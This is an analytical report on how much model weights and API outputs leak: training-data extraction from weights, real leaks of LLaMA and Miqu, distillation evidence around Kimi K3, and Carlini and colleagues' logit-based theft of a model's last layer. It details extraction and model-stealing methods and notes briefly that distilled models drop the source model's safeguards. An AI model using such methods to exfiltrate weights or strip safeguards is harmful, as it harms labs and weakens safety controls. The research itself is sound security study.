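|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
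| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The similar scores on exam questions are weak evidence, because a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Instruction following is a better test, because models learn it mainly in post-training, and the extracted data did much worse on it. Barbero and colleagues suspect that they extracted too few instruction-following examples.

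The method also recovered tasks from reinforcement learning, which surprised the researchers because that stage rewards good answers and never trains a model to imitate the questions. The model Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote out some of its training questions word for word, and training had made some questions about a million times more probable. The team then trained a model on 57,000 public maths tasks, extracted 57,000 tasks from it and used those to train a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy did about as well as the first model on four maths benchmarks.

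Customers of a closed model can't easily do this because the provider's software inserts the markers for them, but someone who had stolen the weights could.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public text that could stand in for data a model does not recite. They assumed that the attacker has the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction in which training moved the model. It is also possible to calculate, for any piece of text, which way training on it would push the weights. The program searches a large collection for the set of texts with the highest total of

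push(text) · (final weights − base weights)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Simply taking the best-scoring texts gave many near-duplicates, so the program picks them one at a time and allows for those it already has.

They tested this on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of sorting texts into categories. Their program then chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages to replace those examples. On news stories in four categories, a model trained on the chosen passages got 80 per cent right, compared with 66 per cent for randomly chosen passages and 88 per cent for the real data. The program's choices thus closed about two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data. They closed two-fifths of the gap on a task with 14 categories, and a third on film reviews.

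The chosen passages were hardly closer to the real data than random ones, sharing 85 per cent of its vocabulary in the news task against 82 per cent for random passages. Morris and colleagues had found text that affects a model in a similar way to the real data. That text is useful to a rival who wants to train a different model, but a thief already has a model trained on the real data. The researchers' method also needs the base model, which a thief would get only if the lab kept it where the thief could reach it.

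*WARP* (2026) tries to recover only the proportions in which a developer mixed different kinds of text. It compares a model's weights with the traces that known datasets leave in weights. The method beat the alternatives on GPT-2 Small, including on copies whose training had stopped early or gone on too long. Labs work hard to find good proportions, so this could become the more useful kind of leak. But every model in these three studies is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

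### What the weights leave out

Training adjusts the weights many times, but the file holds only their final values. Different sequences of adjustments can produce similar values, so a thief cannot work out which data came first, how large each adjustment was or when the lab changed the data mixture. The programs and grading criteria that decide rewards in reinforcement learning are separate from the weights. The finished model gives some idea of what the lab rewarded, but it doesn't show how the lab stopped the model from earning rewards by exploiting flaws in the grading.

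A released model's weights don't record the lab's failed experiments, because the lab ran those on other copies of the model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Most of what OpenAI paid to learn that year is therefore missing from the weights of its released models, except where it led to choices that turned out well.

### DeepSeek's weights with and without the papers

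DeepSeek's V3 release helps show what rivals can learn from weights alone, because the company posted the weights a day before its technical report. On 25 December 2024, the day the weights appeared, Willison noted that the model had 685 billion parameters and 256 experts, of which it used eight for each token. The report added that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips, and explained how it balanced the load across the experts and worked around the slow connections between chips. Outsiders could have guessed some of this from the weights but not confirmed it.

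R1 came out the following month with both weights and a paper, and other teams soon rebuilt what the paper explained. Researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for about $30, with a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle. Open-Reasoner-Zero was a similar effort. Both teams started from Alibaba's Qwen base models and could have done the work without R1's weights. Hugging Face's Open R1 project, which set out to recreate the code and data DeepSeek had withheld, did use the weights, but mainly to generate worked solutions for training other models.

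DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 without a new paper. By the company's figures, its score on the 2025 AIME, a hard American maths contest for school pupils, rose from 70 to 87.5 per cent. DeepSeek credited extra computing and unspecified improvements to its post-training methods. Anyone could run the new model and compare each of its weights with the old version's, but they could not tell from the comparison what DeepSeek did differently. Morris and colleagues mention much public speculation about the data behind R1, although DeepSeek has published both the base model and the finished one, which are the two models their method needs.

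A competitor could copy V3's arrangement of experts from the model files, as Thinking Machines largely did for Inkling, but without DeepSeek's paper it would have had to work out for itself why the arrangement was good. This supports the view that ideas are an asset separate from the weights.

### Leaks and thefts so far

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Within ten days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that could run a compressed version on a laptop, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned the smallest model into a passable assistant called Alpaca. Alpaca cost under $600 to make and was trained on 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models. The leak let hobbyists do the same without applying to Meta for access. Meta sent takedown notices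 over some copies, but in July it published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

Meta's paper on LLaMA listed the sources of the training text and their proportions. In April the start-up Together and its partners, who wanted to rebuild the model, used that list to assemble a similar public dataset, RedPajama. They could not have learned from the leaked weights what to collect.

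In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a leaked model from the French lab Mistral AI on Hugging Face. The 70-billion-parameter model, called Miqu, was posted only in compressed form. People who examined it found that its design matched Llama 2's and that it answered much like Mistral's commercial model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2. Hobbyists converted Miqu back to a format suitable for fine-tuning and merged it with other models. Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, less than a month after Mensch's statement.

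People with legitimate access appear to have leaked both LLaMA and Miqu. Earlier, in October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a smaller company that sells a writing and image service. Its image model soon circulated online, and hobbyists built many other models on it.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier lab's closed weights. Two incidents that year came close in different ways.

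In May a criminal group called TeamPCP stole about 450 code repositories from Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes about 5 gigabytes of source code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models, which the group offered for about $25,000. Mistral said the data did not come from its core repositories, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* traces the incident to one developer's device. The same wave of attacks reached two OpenAI employees' systems, and the attackers got credentials for some of OpenAI's repositories. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that code was on sale again in September, but that Mistral denied a second breach and the material looked a lot like what was stolen in May.

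So TeamPCP had tools for making models but no model, as far as anyone has reported. Its asking price was far below the cost of training one. Either the code was as unimportant as Mistral said, or the group didn't know what it was worth.

The other incident, at Fireworks AI, did involve models. The American company, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October and at first said it had no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it said the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese report, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), describes the models as incomplete model weights. Neither report names their owners. Customers often use companies like Fireworks to run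 or adapt open-weight models, as Notion did, so the secret part may have been the fine-tuning.

Fireworks took about five weeks to learn the extent of its first breach. A lab that says early on that no weights are missing may therefore be sincere but mistaken. States also have good reason to keep a successful theft secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened.

### What a thief needs, and for how long the model is worth having

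A thief needs a lot of hardware to use a frontier model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes even at four bits each, and a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory. Running one copy would take at least two of these servers, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each. Selling the model to many customers takes far more servers, along with software that splits the work among the chips. Free programs do this for published designs, but a thief might have to write or steal the software for a closed lab's design.

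States and large companies can manage all this. Criminals can make money more easily by breaking into a company's account with an AI provider and reselling the access while the victim pays for the computing. Google's security researchers call this LLMJacking and have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The AI company Fireworks linked its own breaches to LLMJacking.

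A stolen model also loses value as free ones improve. Epoch AI, comparing models up to May 2026, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, though the margins of error overlap. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a thief would have a noticeable advantage while it lasted.

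A thief who spent 26 days copying the weights, as in the earlier example, would have about three months left of the four-month advantage, minus the time needed to get the model running.

This calculation applies to models that are on sale, because Epoch AI compares released models. A lab's unreleased model could be further ahead, and a state might want it for one skill, such as hacking, where the gap is wider than average. A thief with a good post-training team could also keep improving the stolen model, much as Anysphere lawfully improved Kimi K2.5.

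### Weights as a teacher

A thief can also use a stolen model to train other models, and can do this better than a paying customer could. Someone with the weights can see all of the model's reasoning and the probability of every possible token. They can then train a student model to match those probabilities, which is distillation in its original sense and is not possible through an API. The thief also has the tokenizer, so the student can split text in the same way.

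The thief can also generate as much text as the hardware allows. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude came to about 1.5 trillion tokens at the low end of the estimates. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at no more than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, generating 1.5 trillion tokens on the thief's own machines would cost about $7.5 million.

Someone who already has the teacher's weights might still want a student, because a small model is cheaper to run and harder to trace. The student has its own weights, so a mark hidden in the stolen weights would not carry over. This is one reason an outsider might never learn of a theft, even if the thief sold the student openly.

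### Evidence that would settle it

A direct test would be to give two equally skilled teams the same chips and ask each to train a successor to an existing model. One team would get only the model's weights, and the other a full account of how the lab built it. If the team with the weights kept up, it would mean that someone who steals a model's weights also gets the research behind it. An open-weight developer could run a cheaper version by publishing a model some months before its paper and checking how much of the method outsiders worked out in between.

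Closed labs could measure for themselves how much of their post-training data can be recovered from a model's weights. They have both the weights and the original data, so they could run Barbero and colleagues' extraction on a frontier model and publish the share they recovered. A large share would mean that a thief who takes the model also gets much of the lab's most carefully made data.

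## How much capability training on outputs transfers

Training on a stronger model's outputs can pass on a narrow skill quickly and cheaply. It is far less certain how much of a frontier model's general ability transfers this way. The best published estimate is a weak guess that the method reduces the computing needed severalfold, and no lab has released a controlled measurement. The amount transferred depends heavily on whether the student model is trained on the teacher's probabilities, its written reasoning or only its answers.

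### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Distillation in its original sense reduces the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, a measure of how far apart the two lists are. In his lecture on post-training, Lambert derives the formula. At one position in a text it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(w) × log( q(w) / p(w) )

Here q(w) is the probability the teacher gives the word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The training program adds the divergences for every position in the text.

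A rival using an API sees only the word the teacher chose, so it has to train on a simpler quantity:

loss = −log p(chosen word)

This is the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. It is close to zero when the student model already gives the word a high probability, and it rises steeply when that probability is low.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the text so far is "She drinks". The teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to "tea", 0.2 to "coffee" and 0.1 to "water", while the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.085. Each training step pushes the student's score for a word up or down by the gap between a target and the student's current probability. If the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, those are the targets. If it is trained only on text, the target is 1 for the word that appears and 0 for the other two.

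| Word | Teacher | Student | Push from the probabilities | Push if the text says "tea" | Push if the text says "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

A sentence that ends in "tea" pushes all three scores the right way but too hard, and one that ends in "water" pushes two of them the wrong way. If the teacher wrote the sentence ten times, ending it with "tea" seven times, "coffee" twice and "water" once, the average of the ten pushes would exactly equal the push from the probabilities. Training on text therefore gives the same result in the long run, but it takes many more examples. A language model rarely gets the same context twice, so the student has to combine what it learns from similar sentences. If the teacher always returned its most likely word, the student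 would never see "coffee" or "water" and would learn that "tea" was certain.

Errors can also compound in a student trained only on its teacher's text. It will make mistakes that the teacher would not, and after the first one it is in a situation its training never covered. In the theory of imitation learning, which Lambert offers as an analogy, the accumulated error can grow with the square of a task's length, so a task ten times longer could have a hundred times the error. If the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, the error grows only in proportion to the length.

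Labs that hold the teacher's weights increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token by log q(w) − log p(w). In the example, "tea" would score +0.34, "coffee" −0.41 and "water" −0.69. Alibaba said that for its Qwen3 models this took about a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning would need and gave better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

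Most labs now use on-policy distillation on their own models. They train specialist models in areas such as maths and code, then distil them all into a single student, usually of the same size. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers, and DeepSeek-V4 was trained in a similar way. When a Chinese lab's technical report mentions distillation, it may well mean this, so the word alone isn't evidence that the lab copied a rival.

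### Grading answers, setting tasks and correcting attempts

A paying customer can also use a strong model as a judge. Lambert estimates that a person's opinion on which of two answers is better costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes using the company's own model, V3, as a judge. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four scores, threw out pairs that were too close, and used the remaining 66,000 pairs to train a separate reward model, which could grade as many new answers as the training needed.

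A rival could use Claude instead of V3 as the teacher, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of a different form of this. The number of exchanges with Claude can understate how much the rival gains, because it needs the teacher only until the reward model is ready.

The same is true of tasks. A worked answer gives a student model one training example, but the model can attempt a task with an automatic check thousands of times. Lambert thinks finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set today, especially prompts that come with an environment the lab can later use for reinforcement learning.

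An outsider can even approximate on-policy distillation through text alone. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes student models that could consult a stronger model during long tasks and then learned to work without it. The training scored the students' own attempts, and a version that instead imitated the responses given after consultation finished 4.4 points lower. The 4-billion-parameter student gained 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 5.3 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which tests software engineering. The 9-billion-parameter student gained 9.9 and 4.4 points, which brought it within 0.3 points of a larger model of the same generation. These are solid gains for small models, but both students remain far from the frontier.

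### What imitation copied in 2023

In early 2023 many developers thought that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had nearly matched it. Vicuna's creators claimed 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. To test this belief, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). They didn't need to query ChatGPT to imitate it across a broad range of tasks, because its users had already posted tens of thousands of conversations online.

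About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They judged the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better about 70 per cent of the time. On benchmarks of exam questions, factual questions and coding, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. Adding more data did not help. Asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another, the best student produced a tidy list that was completely inaccurate. It had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style, and crowd workers without expert knowledge could miss the errors.

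Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about facts in Wikipedia, modelled on ten examples. A student model trained on these pairs improved sharply and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helped far more than extra imitation data. They estimated that their data was about a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining, and were not sure that collecting much more was feasible. Anthropic now accuses Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting roughly the amount that looked impractical in 2023. In February 2026, Lambert estimated the two companies' campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is 1,000 to 2,700 times the largest set the team had used.

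### Reasoning traces and DeepSeek's smaller models

The kind of text has changed as well as the amount. Most of the conversations from 2023 contained finished answers. The answer to a hard sum does not show how to reach it, so the student can only memorise it. A reasoning trace breaks the problem into steps that even a small model may be able to do, and includes the checks and second attempts between them, so the student mostly learns to combine abilities it partly has.

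Fine-tuning sets have grown in both the number and length of their examples. By Lambert's figures, Stanford's Alpaca had 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens in 2023, while OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning set from 2025, had 1.2 million examples and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from about 190 tokens to more than 8,000.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares the two kinds of text directly, using Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, as the student. The untuned model got 0.76 per cent of school maths problems right. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.4 per cent, while training on traces from Gemini, Claude or GPT models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. The untuned score is very low for a model of this size, so part of the jump probably came from the student learning to write out its working at all. On harder competition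 problems the traces added little, with scores of 12 to 16 per cent, against 11 per cent for answers alone.

DeepSeek provided the best-known evidence in January 2025. It first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no worked examples, which raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths contest, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. After further training, the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek then fine-tuned several open-weight models on R1's written reasoning. Epoch AI lists the results for those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

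| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The best student kept most of R1's skill at maths. It has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, but R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, which is nearly the same as the student's total. Smaller students lost much more. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four choices.

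*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small models trained on R1's outputs did better than small models DeepSeek trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. This is the strongest published evidence for the view that outputs matter most, because R1's text gave the small models abilities that reinforcement learning alone did not.

The AIME has only 30 questions a year, though, so each is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports dozens of runs of the 32B student. The student's scores on the 2024 contest ranged from 60 to 80 per cent and averaged about 72, as DeepSeek had reported. On the 2025 contest, held after the model came out, it averaged about 57. DeepSeek reported 70 per cent for R1 on that contest, so the gap between teacher and student widened from about 8 points to 13. With so few questions, this could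 be partly luck, but we would also expect it if the student had learned the style of older contest problems better than it had learned to reason.

### Estimates of the gain for a frontier lab

These student models were small, and DeepSeek was copying its own model. The dispute is about labs like Moonshot, which train models with more than a trillion parameters and have working methods of their own. Epoch AI guesses that training on outputs narrows a tenfold computing gap severalfold, but it bases this on three pieces of evidence and calls the numbers patchy.

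In the table above, Epoch AI compared each student's score with the pretraining an ordinary model needs to reach the same score. Distillation reduced the computing needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA, so the measured benefit depends heavily on the test.

Another is Ai2's Olmo 3, which Epoch AI says outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is "narrowing the gap" to the equivalent Qwen 3 model. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound on the savings from distillation.

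The third is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time. But in 2023 crowd preferences also made imitation models look more capable than they were, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

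Rivals do not seem to be short of tokens, and the harder part is using them. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. At the $15 per million that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, they would cost $60,000. The 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate are 37 to 100 times as many, and 7 to 20 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

In Interconnects, Lambert described the benefit as "very jagged". A lab without a training pipeline for a skill can get a massive boost from a few well-chosen outputs. In February he thought Claude was a valuable teacher for agents because no other model handled long tasks as well. He expected this advantage to shrink within months, as it had in maths, where labs can now choose among many good teachers. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training but doubted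 that it was crucial. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

By August he was more sceptical. In *How distillation is used today* he writes that outputs help most when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The lab gathers prompts, has a frontier model answer them, and fine-tunes its own model on the answers. That only begins a "long, strenuous process" of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning. His view is an experienced developer's judgement, and he gives no figure for the gain.

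One of his reasons is weaker now. He dismissed the reports that labs had used Claude inside a reinforcement-learning pipeline because the number of samples was very small, but Anthropic has since raised its count for DeepSeek about eightyfold in its September report.

Anthropic has argued the opposite since September. It says its own research found "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says the gains spread to subjects the exchanges barely cover, because a model uses its reasoning on almost every task.

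Anthropic is in the best position to know, since it has the teacher model and the logs. But it has not said which student models it trained, how many exchanges it used, or how it measured the improvement. The campaigns in its September report range from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so it is unclear how many "fewer" means. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

The idea that gains spread to other tasks seems to conflict with the 2023 result, in which student models improved only on tasks their training data covered. Both could be right, because a student cannot learn facts that are missing from its training text, but a habit of working step by step and checking the result can help with any subject it already knows something about.

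### Where distillation stops helping

A student model can be too small to benefit from a better teacher. The teacher in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) is a program that calls a language model between 3 and 85 times on each problem, and it did better with more calls. But a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to do the same work alone, showed no clear improvement as its teacher got better. Longer training did not help, and adjusting all of the student's weights rather than a portion of them helped only a little. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. This limit affects hobbyists and phone makers more than Moonshot, whose students are as large as many teachers.

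A good teacher can also make a student worse. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to a student that was already competent. The student's probabilities moved steadily closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on new problems fell by an average of 8.9 points over three runs. The runs varied a lot (0, −6.7 and −20 points), so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but changing the teacher, the formula or the software did not produce a gain. A lab that tracked only its training loss would miss the drop.

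The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert says the builders of OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to switch to the newest, strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found that different teachers also pass on different skills when distilled into models of under a billion parameters. A student of a reasoning model wrote better summaries than a student of a much larger model, scoring 75.1 against 71.0. The larger model's student was better at sorting articles into categories, scoring 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the students of two smaller teachers. The larger model's data had also been processed differently, so the teacher may not fully explain these differences. If this holds at the frontier, a lab could not copy Claude completely by collecting more of its outputs, and would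 have to find out by experiment which teacher suits which skill.

Reinforcement learning is the most expensive work that a lab training on a rival's outputs still has to do for itself. Zhipu fine-tuned its GLM-5 model and then ran separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general behaviour, according to Interconnects. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and then ran a single round covering coding, vision, reasoning and agents. R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME came entirely from reinforcement learning. A lab needs its own chips, tasks and engineers for this training, even if a rival's model wrote some of the tasks or graded some of the answers.

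### The gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and the two models are close in capability. SCSP reports that Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts K3 within three points of Fable 5, at a much lower cost per task. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01.

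However, many things could have produced a gap of that size. K3 is nearly twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 and uses two design changes of Moonshot's own, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, according to the company's Kimi blog. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cites smuggled NVIDIA chips as another possible factor. Chinese developers have also read the same papers as everyone else. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

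The trend over time doesn't single out one cause either. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that K3 is at least four months behind and more likely six, and notes that a preliminary score places it exactly on the Chinese trend line. If Moonshot had gained an unusual advantage from distilling Claude, K3 should have landed above that line, unless earlier Chinese models had benefited as much. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues instead that the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation. More distillation would explain that, but so would more chips or better publicity about what works.

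Mowshowitz thinks distillation, "likely largely from Fable", clearly contributed to K3's capabilities but is far from the full explanation for them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. The two releases were only five weeks apart, which supports his view.

K3 came first in a ranking of code for web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Some American models come close to 90 per cent. This pattern fits distillation, since Anthropic says coding was one of the skills Moonshot collected, but it fits equally well if Moonshot simply cared more about selling a coding model than about research maths. The coding ranking also depends on people's preferences, which can reward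 a pleasing style, and a model trained only to imitate another would not normally surpass it.

A lab could separate these causes by post-training one base model several times, with the same tasks and the same amount of computing. One version would get no outputs from a rival's model, and others would get 400,000, 20 million and 150 million exchanges with Claude, roughly the sizes of the Xiaomi, Moonshot and Alibaba campaigns. Another version would get as many exchanges with an open-weight model. The lab would then test all of them on problems written after training finished.

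The uplift would be the difference in capability between the version trained without outputs and each of the others. The lab could also measure it as the extra compute the first version needed to catch up. If training on the open-weight model's outputs helped as much as training on Claude's, access to Claude would have given the rival little that it could not have got from a model it could download legally.

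Moonshot could run this test with its own data, but it has little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could run it on its own using an open-weight model, and its remarks about its research suggest that it has already done something similar. The US agencies that call distillation the "core" of Chinese AI development would need a result like this to support that claim.

### Whether safeguards transfer

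Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it. This must be true of some safeguards, such as the programs that run alongside Claude and block dangerous requests, because training on Claude's outputs does not copy those programs.

A rival that trained on Claude's refusals could pick up its tendency to refuse. But a rival that collects coding sessions will see few refusals and will probably discard them, since they are no use as worked examples. DeepSeek's interest in Claude's harmless replies to political questions suggests that a lab can copy a model's way of declining requests when it wants to.

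The student therefore ends up with whatever safety training its maker adds. For R1, DeepSeek built a set of 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to train a model that rewards safe behaviour.

Anthropic's more worrying claim is that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either. This is plausible, because the model may already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining and lack only the skill to apply it. But a lab could also teach that skill through its own reinforcement learning. To tell how much danger distillation adds, Anthropic would have to compare the distilled model with one trained equally well without access to Claude.

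## What an API reveals besides its answers

An API shows outsiders how a model behaves but only a little about how the lab built it. They have worked out the width of a few closed models, estimated the size of others and found some clues to their design. For a while, APIs also returned reasoning text, which is much more useful to a rival, but most closed labs now hide it. A lab that uses a rival's model also shows that rival what it is working on.

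### The last layer

The most precise leak came from the probabilities that some APIs returned along with their answers. A model represents the text it is reading as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is its hidden dimension, or width. Its last layer turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If g is the list of h numbers and z is the list of scores, then

z = W · g

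where W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, took advantage of the fact that the vocabulary is much larger than h. Every list of scores that the model can produce is a mixture of the same h columns, so the scores occupy a space of only h dimensions, however many tokens there are.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "tea", "coffee" and "water", and a hidden dimension of two, so its last layer computes every score from two numbers, a and b. It scores "tea" as a, "coffee" as b and "water" as a + b. An outsider who sees the scores (2, 1, 3), (1, 1, 2) and (4, 3, 7) can see that the third is always the sum of the other two. All the points lie on a plane, so the model must be working with two numbers.

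To find a real model's width, h, the outsider collects more than h lists of scores, stacks them in a matrix and computes its rank, which is the largest number of rows none of which is a mixture of the others. As lists are added, the rank stops growing at h. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, it levelled off at 2,047. Carlini and colleagues got the width right or missed it by one for five of the six open models they tried. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

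The outsider can also recover the last layer, W, from the same matrix, but only multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. In the three-word example, the outsider can find the plane but not which two directions on it the model uses as a and b.

The last layer is a very small part of a model. In DeepSeek-V3, it holds about 927 million of the model's 685 billion numbers, or 0.14 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because the calculations between layers are not simple multiplications that an outsider can undo.

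No commercial API returned the complete list of scores. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and had a setting, called logit bias, that let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these two features revealed enough to reconstruct the whole list. The team tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
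|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

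A second team had found the same weakness independently and thought no such change was necessary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) argued that the benefits to customers outweighed the harm to providers, because customers could use the scores to detect that a provider had changed the model. Removing logit bias would also inconvenience developers, who use it to keep a model's answers within a fixed format. The harm to providers was small. Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and regarded it as proof that an API could leak some of a model's weights.

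### What outsiders can still measure

Outsiders can still estimate a model's width, but less accurately and at far greater expense. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that returns only the probability of the token the model chose and doesn't let users set a logit bias. They estimated the width from many repeated requests, and the number of layers and total number of parameters from response times.

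The team tested 32 open models. Its estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models. For models above three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and parameter count were within about 53 per cent if it already knew the width, which an outsider would not know. When the team used its own estimates of width instead, the average error for parameter count was about 65 per cent.

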